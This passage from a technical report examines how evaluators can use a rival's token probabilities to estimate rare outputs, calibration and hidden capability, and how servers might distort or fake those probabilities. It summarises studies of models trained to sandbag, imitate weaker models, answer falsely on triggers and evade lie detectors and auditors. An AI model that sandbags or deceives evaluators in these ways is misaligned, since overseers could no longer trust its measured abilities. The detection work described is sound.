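They also proposed a method that divides a rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with many internal activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, copies them, changes the copies slightly and repeats. If it keeps the closest tenth each time and reaches the target after six rounds, the estimate is one in a million. The changes follow a distribution fitted to ordinary activations, so a poor fit distorts the estimate. Some of the activations the method reaches may also not correspond to any real text.

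When the measure penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method had the lowest error on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with Quadratic Logit Decomposition on the two-layer model. When the measure penalised underestimates much more heavily, Quadratic Logit Decomposition did better, because its estimates tend to be too high. An evaluator looking for dangerous behaviour would probably prefer that bias. The rankings are least certain for the rarest outputs. At a probability of 10⁻⁹, even 4.3 billion runs produce only about four examples, so the value used as the true probability has a standard error of nearly 50%.

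All these methods need the weights, because they use the model's activations or gradients. Researchers have tested them only on models with at most four layers, and Parulekar and Liu say nobody has tested whether their results hold at modern scale. The experiments also don't cover natural prompts or behaviour that takes more than one token. An evaluator who suspects a planted trigger in a rival's model can't yet use these methods to estimate how likely it is, even if the rival has published the weights.

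## Calibration, and signs that a model knows more than it shows

The earlier sections used token probabilities to predict what a model will write. An evaluator can also check whether the model is right more often when it gives its answer a higher probability. A model whose probabilities separate what it knows from what it guesses is more useful to someone who can't check its answers, and therefore more dangerous if the subject is dangerous. The probabilities might also show that a model is hiding what it knows, but the evidence that they can is much weaker.

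### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.7 are correct. The probability a model gives to its chosen answer is its confidence. Suppose a model answers ten multiple-choice questions, five with a confidence of 0.9 and five with 0.6:

| Confidence | Questions | Correct answers | Share correct | Gap |
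|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

A reliability curve plots the share of answers that are correct against the model's confidence. For a calibrated model, the curve is a diagonal line. Both points here lie below the diagonal, so the model is overconfident. In a real test, the confidences take many values, and the evaluator groups similar ones before plotting.

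The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each group weighted by its number of questions. Here it is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15.

The Brier score, which served earlier as a form of partial credit, combines calibration with other qualities. In this simpler version, an answer counts as 1 if it is correct and 0 if not, and the score is the average squared difference between that number and the confidence. For the ten questions it is (4 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.81 + 2 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.225. It splits into three parts:

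Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and share correct, here 0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.025. It is zero for a calibrated model. Resolution measures how far each group's share correct is from the overall share, 0.6. Both groups differ from it by 0.2, so resolution is 0.2² = 0.04, and higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the overall share and is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The total is 0.025 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.225. The split is exact when all answers in a group have the same confidence, and approximate otherwise.

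This example shows the arithmetic, but ten questions are too few to judge a model. Even a perfectly calibrated model with these confidences would average an ECE of 0.14 on ten questions, because the share correct in a group of five is rarely close to its expected value. The measured 0.15 is therefore not evidence of overconfidence. With 1,000 questions, the calibrated model's average ECE would fall to about 0.014.

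### What calibration says about capability

Resolution is better evidence of capability than reliability is. A model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.6 and gets 60% right is perfectly calibrated, but its resolution is zero, so its confidence can't help a user tell right answers from wrong ones. A user of the overconfident model above could act only on the answers with a confidence of 0.9 and be right 80% of the time. An attacker who has only one attempt would prefer the overconfident model.

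Poor reliability is also easy to fix from outside the model. An evaluator who has graded enough answers can read 0.9 as 0.8 and 0.6 as 0.4, which lowers the Brier score in the example to 0.20 without changing any answer. If a model has the same confidence in every answer, relabelling can't help distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones.

The probabilities can also show whether the correct answer was the model's second choice when its first was wrong. Suppose a model gets 120 of 200 four-option questions right, and the correct option is its second choice on 60 of the other 80. Guessing among the remaining three options would put the correct one second about 27 times. Someone who can test the model's top two answers, for example by running two versions of a program, would find the correct one on 180 of the 200 questions.

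An evaluator with a text-only interface could ask the model for its second guess, or sample repeatedly until a different answer appears. If the model gives its first choice a probability of 0.97 and its second 0.02, the second choice appears about once in 50 samples on average. A top-k report that covers all the options shows the second choice in one query.

For a model that reasons before it answers, the probability of the final token is a poor measure of confidence, because the reasoning has usually settled the answer by then. If seven out of ten reasoning traces lead to answer B, the model's confidence in B is about 0.7, even if the letter B has a probability of 0.99 at the end of each of those seven traces. An evaluator who used 0.99 as the model's confidence would judge the model badly overconfident.

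### What post-training does to calibration

Researchers found early on that post-training, which teaches a pretrained model to follow instructions and give answers people like, can damage calibration.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested pretrained models with up to 52 billion parameters. The larger ones were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, as long as the options were lettered and the model answered with a letter. A model with post-training looked very overconfident, but recalculating its probabilities at a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected this. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that expected calibration error on part of MMLU, the examination benchmark, rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after it.

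Correcting the temperature changes a model's confidence but keeps its options in the same order. With two options at 0.97 and 0.03, a temperature of 2.5 changes the probabilities to 0.80 and 0.20, so the model's choice stays the same. If one temperature is enough to restore calibration across a whole test, post-training has mainly exaggerated the model's confidence and left its knowledge in place. A server that reports probabilities at the wrong temperature would produce the same pattern, so overconfidence alone doesn't show whether post-training or the server caused it.

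These results are several model generations old. An outsider can repeat OpenAI's comparison on an open-weight model if the developer publishes both the pretrained and final versions, but not on GPT-6 Astra, whose interface returns only text. Researchers have since mostly studied whether confidence separates good answers from bad ones, which is closer to resolution than to ECE.

### Whether token probabilities express beliefs

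Wagner and Abend (2026), in *Express Your Doubts*, object to reading token probabilities as a model's estimates of what is true. They distinguish three things a probability could describe: what people tend to write, what a good answer would be, and what happens in the world.

Their example is a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. If a model is trained only to continue text, its probabilities will reflect how often people write "heads" and "tails", which may have little to do with this coin. A model trained to give correct answers should predict heads every time, because that makes it right 60% of the time, whereas saying heads in 60% of its replies and tails in 40% would make it right only 52% of the time. Its probability for "heads" should be 1, even if it knows the coin's true bias. We should expect the number 60% only from a model that has to state the probability in words.

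On this view, post-training works as intended when it concentrates probability on the best answer. Reinforcement learning rewards individual replies, so a model gets the highest reward by always giving the best one. In practice, developers also penalise the model for moving too far from the pretrained model, which keeps some probability on other replies. Wagner and Abend conclude that what researchers call overconfidence is a "category error", because nobody should have expected the two numbers to match. They also argue that training a model to predict guarantees nothing about the options below its first choice, which casts doubt on the use of second choices described above.

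They recommend asking the model to state its probabilities in its answer. They concede that stated probabilities are often badly calibrated too, but think better training can fix this.

Wagner and Abend describe the opposing view as the claim that token probabilities are reliable estimates of facts, either in models trained on text alone or even in models that have to pick an answer. There is some evidence for the claim about models trained on text alone. Wagner and Abend include Kadavath and colleagues among the papers they criticise, and say these papers generally find poor calibration that instruction training makes worse. That summary omits the good calibration of the larger pretrained models. This good calibration fits Wagner and Abend's theory better than they suggest, because the text after an examination question is usually the correct answer, so predicting the text is nearly the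 same task as estimating the truth.

An evaluator also doesn't need to assume that the probabilities are beliefs. If the correct option ranks second on 60 of the 80 questions a model got wrong, that is a measured fact about the model, however it was trained. The objection shows that an evaluator must check a model's probabilities against graded answers before using them as estimates of correctness. It doesn't affect the earlier estimates of how often a model will write something, because those use the probabilities only to describe the model's output.

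The choice between reading probabilities and asking for them is partly an empirical one, and Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, compared the two. They gave models scenarios with conflicting incentives but no instruction to lie. Each model stated how likely its answer was to be true. The researchers also averaged the probabilities of all the tokens in each reply, and measured "P(True)" by showing the model its answer in a new conversation and reading the probability that it would call the answer true. Another language model, which could see the reasoning, judged which replies were deceptive. The table gives the AUROC of each signal for picking out those replies, where 0.5 is guessing:

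| Model and test | Stated belief | P(True) | Average token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, DeceptionBench | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-32B, MASK | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, DeceptionBench | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, MASK | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.74 |

In every row, asking the model worked at least as well as reading its token probabilities, which supports Wagner and Abend. A third model, GPT-OSS-20B, gave the opposite result on DeceptionBench (0.60 for stated belief and 0.75 for token probability), but that test included only about 30 deceptive replies.

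Asad and colleagues got a different result with models that other researchers had trained to answer yes-or-no questions falsely whenever the prompt contained a trigger, such as a female name. In four of the six combinations of model and trigger they examined, average token probability separated false answers from correct ones better than stated belief did. One version of Qwen2.5-72B gave its false answers an average stated belief of 0.87, about the same as for its correct ones, and its token probabilities did not separate the two either (AUROC 0.45).

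A foreign evaluator can get stated probabilities through any interface. But they are ordinary output, so the developer can train the model to state any probability. Token probabilities are also unreliable if the developer has trained the model to deceive.

### Deliberate underperformance

A model may score below its ability on purpose, or because its developer trained it to. Researchers call this sandbagging. A rival might use it to avoid export controls, hide a military capability or conceal its progress from a foreign government.

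The crudest sign that a model knows more than it shows is a score far below chance, which is visible in its text answers alone. A model that guesses at random on 200 four-option questions gets 50 right on average. The chance that it gets 20 or fewer is about 1 in 14 million, so a model with that score almost certainly recognises the correct answers and avoids them. Psychologists use the same reasoning to catch patients who fake memory loss.

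A model can escape this test by underperforming without falling significantly below chance. Cacioli (2026), in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, followed up a pilot study in which small models were told to underperform but did not score significantly below chance in any of 12 test conditions. The new study gave 2,000 ten-option questions to three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Two largely ignored the instruction to underperform. The third, Llama-3-8B, fell from 38.0% to 21.7%, still about twice the 10% expected from guessing.

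Llama-3-8B did this by favouring certain positions. It answered E to 51% of the questions, and to 50% after Cacioli rotated the options so that each letter stood for a different answer. It got 72% right when the correct answer was at E and 4% when it was at A. An evaluator can see this pattern by counting letters, without using probabilities. Cacioli warns that a more sophisticated model might not show such a pattern, and that nobody has measured how often honest models show one under other unusual prompts.

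#### Low weight on the correct option

Token probabilities could help reveal hidden knowledge when a model scores at the level of guessing. Suppose it gets 50 of the 200 four-option questions right. If it is guessing, the correct option should have the lowest probability in about a third of the 150 questions it gets wrong, or about 50. If that happens 75 times, the chance of a result at least that extreme from guessing is below 1 in 10,000. Although the score alone is consistent with guessing, the model seems to be pushing the correct option down.

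Sampled text can show the same thing if the model spreads its probability widely, because one option will be missing from repeated samples. But after post-training, a model may give its chosen wrong answer a probability of 0.98 and the other three options 0.015, 0.004 and 0.001. It would take thousands of samples per question to tell the last two options apart, but only one query with a top-k report.

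The sign has innocent explanations too. Test writers choose wrong options that look right, and a weak model may assign all of them higher probabilities than the correct one. A bias toward certain answer letters can also distort the ranks. The evaluator should shuffle the options and compare the results with those of weaker models known not to be hiding anything. If the correct option ranks last much more often for the rival's model than for the weaker models, ignorance is a less likely explanation.

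There appears to be no published test of this sign on a frontier model. The nearest evidence, from smaller models and related methods, is mostly discouraging.

#### When the developer trains the model to imitate a weaker one

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, describes a contest between two teams. One team trained five models. Two of them did worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were honest but had odd habits, such as using too many double negatives. The second team had 160 working hours to find the underperformers by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining internal activations. It classified only one of the five correctly and flagged all three honest models as underperformers.

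The first team found underperforming models harder to catch when it had trained them to imitate the outputs of a real weaker model. Training them to copy the weaker model's probabilities, instead of only its answers, also helped them escape detection. A model that copied those probabilities perfectly would rank the options as the weaker model does and have the same calibration, so the check described above would not detect it. A rival developer is well placed to do this because it usually has older, weaker models of its own to copy.

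#### A lie detector built on token probabilities

In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving of the UK AI Security Institute tested a lie detector that uses follow-up questions, like that of Sam and colleagues. But its 50 yes-or-no questions are unrelated to the original answer, and its formula is trained on known lies and honest answers from the same model.

The detector worked well on models told to lie about facts they knew. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) was 0.85 on the two Qwen models that Cooney and colleagues built on in their main experiment. They then trained 13 versions of these models, each with 27 billion parameters, to have a secret habit and deny it. One such habit was underperforming on mathematics questions in English but not in other languages. Across these 13 versions, the detector's balanced accuracy fell to 0.50,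 which is no better than guessing.

Training doesn't fully explain the failure, because the detector still did little better than chance when Cooney and colleagues used instructions instead of training to produce one of the secret habits. It seems to have learned to recognize lies about trivia, and that did not carry over to a different kind of lie. The experiment also tested whether models lied about underperforming. It did not measure the probability of the correct answer while they underperformed, so it did not try the ranking test above.

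#### Uncertainty while stating falsehoods

Another possible trace is that a model becomes less certain of its words when it says something false. Asad and colleagues tested this by recording the probability of every token while three models answered the same 100 two-option questions, first normally and then with an instruction to give an incorrect answer plainly. They also calculated entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more tokens:

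| Model | Average token probability, normal → false | Entropy in nats, normal → false |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.74 → 0.69 | 0.76 → 0.92 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.67 → 0.66 | 0.82 → 0.86 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.63 → 0.67 | 1.11 → 0.98 |

When giving false answers, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM became less certain, but Qwen became more certain. An evaluator who learned from GPT-OSS-20B that falsehoods raise entropy would therefore mistake Qwen's false answers for especially honest ones. With a rival's closed model, the evaluator has no examples of known deception to show whether deception raises or lowers entropy.

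These averages cover whole replies, including the reasoning, so much of the change may reflect different wording or a longer argument. The probability of the answer alone could behave more consistently. The instruction to answer falsely was also given openly, and a model secretly trained to answer falsely might produce its wrong answers as fluently as its right ones.

#### Comparing a model with itself

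A more promising approach is to look for conditions under which the same model does better. For example, the model that Cooney and colleagues trained to underperform at mathematics does better when the same questions are asked in French. Probabilities make such comparisons more sensitive. If the probability of the correct answer rises from 0.01 in English to 0.30 in French, the evaluator has found a large difference even if the model's first choice is wrong in both languages. The evaluator still has to find the right condition, which is practically impossible if it is a secret password.

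If the weights are published, the evaluator can train the model instead. Taylor and colleagues found that training on a single correct demonstration of the test task restored full performance in every underperforming model they had made. Models that underperform unless given a password may be easier to restore than models that underperform for other reasons. The same training also improved some of the honest models, so a higher score after training is good evidence of what the model can do, but not of an intention to hide it.

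## How a server can falsify or distort the probabilities

A rival can mislead an evaluator without retraining its model, because whoever runs the server can change the probabilities after the model computes them, or compute them with a different model. Commercial providers make some of the same changes for ordinary reasons, so wrong probabilities aren't always an attempt to deceive.

The table shows what the simplest changes do to the earlier example, in which tokens A, B and C have logits of 2, 1 and 0. The last column is for a 20-token answer in which the three probabilities are the same at every step and the model writes A each time. The true probability of that answer is about 0.0003.

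| What the server does | Reported A, B, C | How the 20-token answer looks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | Correct |
| Rounds each logprob to the nearest 0.125 | 0.687, 0.253, 0.093 | 1.9 times too likely |
| Reports the top two and rescales them to sum to 1 | 0.731, 0.269, none | 6.6 times too likely |
| Hides B and rescales the others | 0.881, none, 0.119 | 270 times too likely |
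| Reports at temperature 2 | 0.506, 0.307, 0.186 | 230 times too unlikely |
| Reports at temperature 0.5 | 0.867, 0.117, 0.016 | 200 times too likely |

### Distortions with ordinary causes

Some rounding comes from the arithmetic itself. In March 2025, a user in the OpenAI forum thread *Logprob Value of -9999 in API Responses* posted lists of logprobs in which the gaps between tokens were multiples of 0.125, and accused OpenAI of tampering with the values. The accusation is unconfirmed, and rounding could explain the pattern. The bfloat16 number format, widely used for language models, can represent numbers between 16 and 32 only in steps of 0.125, so logits in that range would produce such gaps. The user also complained that the probabilities in some lists added up to more than 100%. In one list the excess was about two parts in ten billion, which is small enough to come from rounding to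 six decimal places.

Providers also shorten the list of probabilities they return. *How to Steer Your Adversary* (2022) reports that OpenAI and another provider, AI21, returned only the top 2% and 0.03% of values respectively, and describes this as a defence against customers who use the probabilities to train a copy of the model. A short list does little harm if the provider leaves the remaining values unchanged. In *Fighting Fire with Fire*, Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026) needed to know how often AI assistants would choose a particular wrong answer to a homework question. They treat any token missing from the list as having zero probability, which gives a safe lower estimate. If the provider has rescaled the list to sum to 1, they disregard the probabilities and count answers over repeated queries.

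OpenAI documents one form of masking in *Class ChatCompletionTokenLogprob*, a reference page for its Java library. A token outside the 20 most likely gets a logprob of −9999. In a poem posted in the March thread, the model wrote "are" after "dreams", and the interface reported −9999. The twentieth most likely token had a logprob of −5.77, so the true probability of "are" could have been anything up to 0.3%. An evaluator who adds −9999 to the other logprobs will conclude that the model could never have written the poem. It is better to use the lowest listed logprob, here −5.77, as an upper bound, as Chauvin and colleagues do for missing tokens.

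Unconfirmed user reports describe masking that doesn't fit this rule. In *Logprobs returning -9999.0*, users report getting this value from one version of GPT-4o at temperature 0, where the server should always choose the most likely token. Another version worked normally, which suggests a fault. A participant in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* claimed that OpenAI calculates the reported values with a separate "fake" softmax to hide information about special tokens (the markers that structure a conversation).

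Implausible probabilities can result from the evaluator's own mistake. In *How do logprobs work for chat completion API (for GPT-4.1)*, a user found that the model nearly always gave a text a score of 8, although the interface reported a probability of about 10⁻¹¹ for that token. Another user got normal values of 90% and 10% from GPT-4.1 on a yes-or-no question, and suspected that the first user had read the list of probabilities for the wrong position in the reply.

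A server can also report the model's probabilities correctly but choose tokens using different ones. Some interfaces let customers add a number, called a logit bias, to a token's logit. According to a blog post, *llm api probs*, OpenAI changed its interface so that the reported logprobs leave out this bias. If a customer adds 2 to the logit of C, the server will write C 42% of the time but still report its probability as 0.090.

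A provider may make such adjustments without telling anyone. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, examined endpoints that serve two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. It classed 26 as plain and set aside 10 that heavily compressed the weights, added their own system prompt or ignored the customer's requested temperature. It also reports that a model developer's own endpoint applied a presence penalty of about 1.5, which subtracts that amount from the logit of every token that has already appeared. In the example, once the model has written A, this penalty changes the sampling probabilities to 0.307, 0.506 and 0.186, making B the most likely token.

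### Tempering

A server can temper the probabilities by changing one setting, the temperature. To report at temperature 2, it divides the logits 2, 1 and 0 by 2, which gives 1, 0.5 and 0. Their exponentials are 2.718, 1.649 and 1, which sum to 5.367, so the reported probabilities are 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186. The ranking is unchanged, and nothing about the three numbers looks odd.

The logprob of A falls from −0.408 to −0.680. Over 20 tokens the difference adds up to 5.45, and e^5.45 is about 230, so an answer of 20 As, the model's most likely token, looks about 230 times less likely than it is. The probabilities of less likely tokens are overstated. An answer of 20 Bs looks 94 times more likely than it is, and one of 20 Cs about two million times more likely.

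The server can do this even without the logits, by raising each true probability pᵢ to the power 1/T and rescaling:

P(i) = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

An evaluator who knows T and sees every probability can reverse the calculation by raising the reported values to the power T and rescaling them to sum to 1. For T = 2, squaring and rescaling 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186 gives the original 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the server reports only the top k tokens, the evaluator can recover only the ratios between those tokens' original probabilities, because the rescaling also depends on the probabilities of the omitted tokens.

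A server can also temper its reported probabilities without falsifying them. If it samples at temperature 0.5 and reports the probabilities it samples from, those probabilities are tempered relative to the conventional temperature of 1, but they correctly describe how it sampled the text.

### Deliberate falsification

Any of these changes is deceptive if the operator makes it to mislead an evaluator. A dishonest operator can also make the change selectively, for example by hiding only the names of dangerous chemicals, or by removing the correct option from the list on some questions and leaving everything else accurate.

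The operator can also invent the values. The closest published precedent comes from IBM, where Lee, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations*, proposed returning misleading probabilities to stop customers from copying a classifier. If yⱼ is the true probability of option j, the server reports

ŷⱼ = α × (yⱼ − β × (s(γ × s⁻¹(yⱼ)) − 1/2))

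Here s is the sigmoid function, s(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). β sets the strength of the distortion, γ sets its shape, and α rescales the results to sum to 1. With β = 0.5 and γ = 1, the example becomes 0.466, 0.298 and 0.236. The method requires the top option to remain the most probable, so users who want only the answer are unaffected. With other values of γ, two different true probabilities can produce the same reported one, which makes the distortion hard to undo.

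Lee and colleagues tested this in the laboratory, mostly on image classifiers with up to 100 options. It would not work on a language model without changes. With the settings above and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the formula would add 0.25 to the probability of every unlikely token before rescaling, so even a token with a true probability of 0.665 would end up at about 0.00002.

A server can also give false answers to selected queries only. *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (2019) describes a server that answers ordinary queries normally but uses a second model to answer those that look like an attempt to copy the first. The second model's predictions are wrong and unrelated to the first model's. A rival could build a similar server that detects test questions instead.

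*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) considers commercial providers that recognise test queries. A provider that serves customers a cheap substitute can pass the check by sending known test prompts to the genuine model. A state that wants to hide a capability would do the reverse, sending test prompts to a weaker model while its customers use the real one.

The most complete deception is consistent substitution, in which the server runs a weaker model for the evaluator, writes all the text with it and reports its true probabilities. The numbers are then correct but describe the wrong model. Something like this may already happen commercially. Bruckner cites a study that tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models and found that the text from 11 of them was statistically incompatible with the published weights. Bruckner also found an endpoint sold under a proprietary brand whose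 one-word answers were indistinguishable from those of an open-weight Qwen model. Both findings are based on the endpoints' text, and neither shows that the provider meant to deceive.

There appears to be no documented case of an AI provider deliberately falsifying token probabilities. IBM's method and the misinformation model are research proposals, and OpenAI discloses its use of −9999 in its documentation. The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that providers don't falsify probabilities, because few people have had a reason to check and many endpoints don't report them.

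### How much each estimate changes

**Option ranking.** Tempering and rescaling don't change the order of the options, so they don't affect which option ranks first, whether the correct one ranks second, or the check for hidden knowledge that counts how often the correct option ranks last. Rounding matters only when options have similar probabilities, since a step of 0.125 can produce a tie between options whose probabilities differ by up to 13%. Masking is much more harmful because it can remove the correct option.

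Tempering does change scores that use the size of the probabilities, making the model look worse on questions it gets right and better on those it gets wrong. In the running example, reporting at temperature 2 worsens the Brier score from 0.18 to 0.37 if A is correct, and improves it from 1.02 to 0.77 if B is correct.

**Sequence scores.** Small errors in each token's probability multiply over a long answer and can reverse a comparison between models. In the earlier example, model Y gave each correct token a probability of 0.8 and model X gave each 0.7, which made Y 14 times as likely to write the whole answer. Suppose there are only two plausible tokens at each step and Y's server reports probabilities computed at temperature 2. The reported probability for each correct token falls from 0.8 to 0.667, so Y appears 0.38 times as likely as X to write the whole answer.

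Rounding to the nearest step usually distorts an answer's probability less because many of the errors cancel. But a token with a probability of 0.95 has a logprob of −0.051, which rounds to zero at a step of 0.125. An answer made up of twenty such tokens would look certain, although its true probability is 0.36.

Reading probabilities takes fewer queries than sampling answers because it removes sampling noise, but it doesn't remove distortion by the server. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.90 on each of 500 four-option questions and splits the rest evenly among the other three. If the server calculates the reported probabilities at temperature 2, it reports 0.63 for the correct option. The evaluator would record a score of 63% with almost no random error, and asking more questions would not correct it. Counting answers sampled at temperature 1 would give about 90%.

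Even a temperature of 1.05 lowers the 0.90 to 0.885, and someone comparing two releases could mistake this drop of 1.5 points for a real decline in ability.

Rare-event estimates are the most fragile, because they depend on very small numbers that the evaluator can't easily check by sampling. Suppose "penguin" has a one-in-a-million probability of being the next word, and a single other token has nearly all the rest. The server would report a probability for "penguin" of about one in a thousand at temperature 2, one in a trillion at temperature 0.5, and zero if it masked the token.

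The error also affects forecasts of the worst prompt. In the earlier example, the forecast for 100,000 prompts was 0.0003, or 10 to the power −3.47. If a temperature of 0.5 doubles the exponent for every test prompt, as it roughly does when another token dominates at each step, it also doubles the forecast's exponent, which lowers the forecast to about 10⁻⁷.

Importance sampling uses the probability of an entire reply, so a constant error of d nats per token multiplies the estimate by e^(dL) for a reply of L tokens. For a reply of 200 tokens, an error of 0.01 changes the estimate by a factor of 7, and an error of 0.05 by a factor of 22,000. A server that always rounds logprobs down to a multiple of 0.125 lowers each by about 0.06 on average, which makes the estimate for a reply of that length roughly 270,000 times too low. Part of the error cancels if the rival's server supplies both probabilities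 in the importance sampling ratio, as it does when the evaluator prompts the same model for the behaviour.

A server can distort a model's calibration by changing the temperature at which it reports probabilities. A temperature above 1 makes the model look less confident than it is, and one below 1 makes it look more confident. A model that gives every correct option a probability of 0.90 gets 90% of its sampled answers right, but a reported confidence of 0.63 would make it look badly underconfident. The same setting can also hide poor calibration: reporting at a temperature of about 2.5 would have made the overconfident model that Kadavath and colleagues tested look well calibrated. Changing the temperature has less effect on resolution, which is the better sign of capability, because it mostly preserves the ranking of answers by confidence. Invented values unrelated to the model's own would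 destroy resolution.

Consistent substitution affects all five uses. If the rival serves model X in place of model Y, the evaluator gets X's scores, rankings, calibration and rare behaviour. Further text samples would agree with these results because they would also come from X.

### Motives and costs

A state may want its models to look weak for the same reasons it might train them to underperform. It may want them to look strong to attract customers and investors, gain leverage in negotiations, or persuade a rival that export controls have already failed. It may want them to look safe if it has agreed to limit dangerous behaviour.

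No single temperature can serve all these aims. Reporting probabilities at a temperature of 0.5 makes a model seem both more capable and safer, because it raises the probabilities of correct answers the model usually gives and lowers those of rare behaviour. Reporting them at 2 makes the model seem weaker at skills it already has, but exaggerates its near-misses and rare failures. A rival would therefore choose a temperature above 1 to hide a skill its model has mastered, and one below 1 to hide a skill the model has nearly acquired. A temperature of 0.5, for example, can reduce the probability of the correct answer from 0.01 to 0.0001. The rival could change the temperature between queries, but would first have to work out what each query was meant to test.

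A server can round, rescale, mask or temper the probabilities with only a few extra operations, since it has already computed the logits. Inventing values is easy for one query but harder for thousands, because the values have to agree with the text the model writes and with each other when the evaluator asks again in a different way.

Substitution requires a second model, although an older and smaller one may cost less per query than the real one. The bigger drawback is that customers who receive the weaker model may leave. The rival can avoid this by giving the substitute only to evaluators, but then it has to identify them, and they can buy access under another name or through a reseller.

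Consistently overstating a model's ability is harder than understating it. Bruckner argues that a server able to reproduce a model's answer distributions on arbitrary prompts is in effect running that model. A rival therefore can't imitate a stronger model on every question unless it has one, but it can still cheat on questions it recognises. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) points out that a provider can return cached answers without running the model, and a rival could store correct answers to a published test and attach high probabilities to them. It could also serve the evaluator a model that is too expensive to offer to the public.

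A rival caught altering its probabilities could plausibly say it was protecting its model from being copied, because accurate probabilities make copying easier. When Lee and colleagues copied a classifier of handwritten digits, 300 samples with true probabilities produced a copy that agreed with the original 97% of the time. With only the chosen labels, the copy needed 19,200 samples to reach 96%. The excuse would be less convincing if the rival altered the probabilities only for an official evaluator and still sent accurate ones to paying customers.

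## Testing the reported probabilities from outside

An outside evaluator can check whether a rival's reported probabilities are consistent, even though it can't see what the server does with them. The probabilities should match the text the server returns, stay roughly the same from day to day, and have the mathematical structure of a language model's output. These checks don't require a copy of the model, but an evaluator that has one can also compare the server's output with the copy's output.

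### Checking the probabilities against the text

The simplest check is to request the same next token many times and count the results. Suppose the server in the running example samples at temperature 1 but reports probabilities computed at temperature 2. It then writes C 9.0% of the time but reports a probability of 18.6%. In 140 samples, the evaluator would expect about 26 Cs from the reported probability but would see about 13. A two-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate detects a difference of this size 90% of the time.

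Small reported probabilities save the most sampling, but they also take far more samples to check. A token with a reported probability of 0.00001 should appear about ten times in a million samples, and chance alone could easily make that 4 or 17. So even a million samples would reliably reveal an error in the report only if the true probability were more than about 2.4 times the reported one, or less than a sixth of it.

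Understatement is harder to catch than overstatement, and a rival that wants to hide a dangerous behaviour would understate its probability. If a server reports one in a thousand for a token whose true probability is one in a million, about 3,700 samples without the token are strong evidence against the report. If the server instead reports one in a trillion, a single appearance of the token would refute the report, but the evaluator would need 2.3 million samples for a 90% chance of seeing one.

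#### Pooling many tokens

The evaluator doesn't have to repeat one prompt. It can pool all the tokens of ordinary replies by comparing surprisal with entropy. The entropy of the reported probabilities qᵢ is the average surprisal they imply:

H = −Σᵢ qᵢ ln qᵢ

If the server draws each token from the probabilities it reports, the mean surprisal over many tokens should approach the mean entropy of the reported distributions.

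| Token | Surprisal according to the report | Reported probability | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.680 | 0.506 | 0.665 |
| B | 1.180 | 0.307 | 0.245 |
| C | 1.680 | 0.186 | 0.090 |

Weighting the surprisals by the reported probabilities gives an entropy of 1.020 nats (calculated before rounding). The server samples the tokens from the true probabilities, so the mean surprisal is 0.893. About 85 tokens are enough to detect this gap with the same error rates as before. Reporting at temperature 0.5 produces a larger gap in the other direction, with a mean surprisal of 0.993 and an entropy of 0.441.

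*API-TAIL* uses the same difference, although it takes the probabilities from the auditor's own copy of the model. It divides the total by its expected spread:

z = Σₜ (sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σₜ σₜ²)

Here sₜ is the surprisal of token t, Hₜ is the entropy at that position, and σₜ² is the variance of the surprisal. If the server samples tokens from the probabilities it reports, z approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so it falls outside ±1.96 about 5% of the time. In the tempered example, z would average −3.3 after 100 tokens.

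#### What a top-k report leaves out

An evaluator can't calculate the full entropy from a top-k report, because the report omits most of the vocabulary. The evaluator can instead treat all the unlisted tokens as one outcome, whose probability is one minus the sum of the listed probabilities. With this change, the test still works, but it can't show how the server divides that probability among the thousands of unlisted tokens.

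Checking the generated text against the reported list can catch a server that rescales the listed probabilities to sum to 1. The rescaled list leaves no probability for any other token, so a single unlisted token in the text contradicts it. If unlisted tokens actually have 9% of the probability, there is a 90% chance of seeing one within 25 tokens. If they have 1%, the same chance requires 230 tokens.

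The loss can be serious when the evidence lies among rare tokens. When *API-TAIL* restricted its scoring to the 20 most likely tokens, its chance of detecting one substitute model fell from 0.69 to 0.08 on replies of up to 400 tokens. The restriction made no difference on replies of up to 30 tokens.

Pooling also provides little evidence about a token that almost never appears. If a server hides "penguin" where its probability is one in a million, the two averages barely change. A server could also report accurate logprobs for the text it generates and falsify only those for text that the evaluator submits. To check for this, the evaluator can submit a reply that the model wrote earlier and compare the two sets of logprobs.

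#### What a mismatch means

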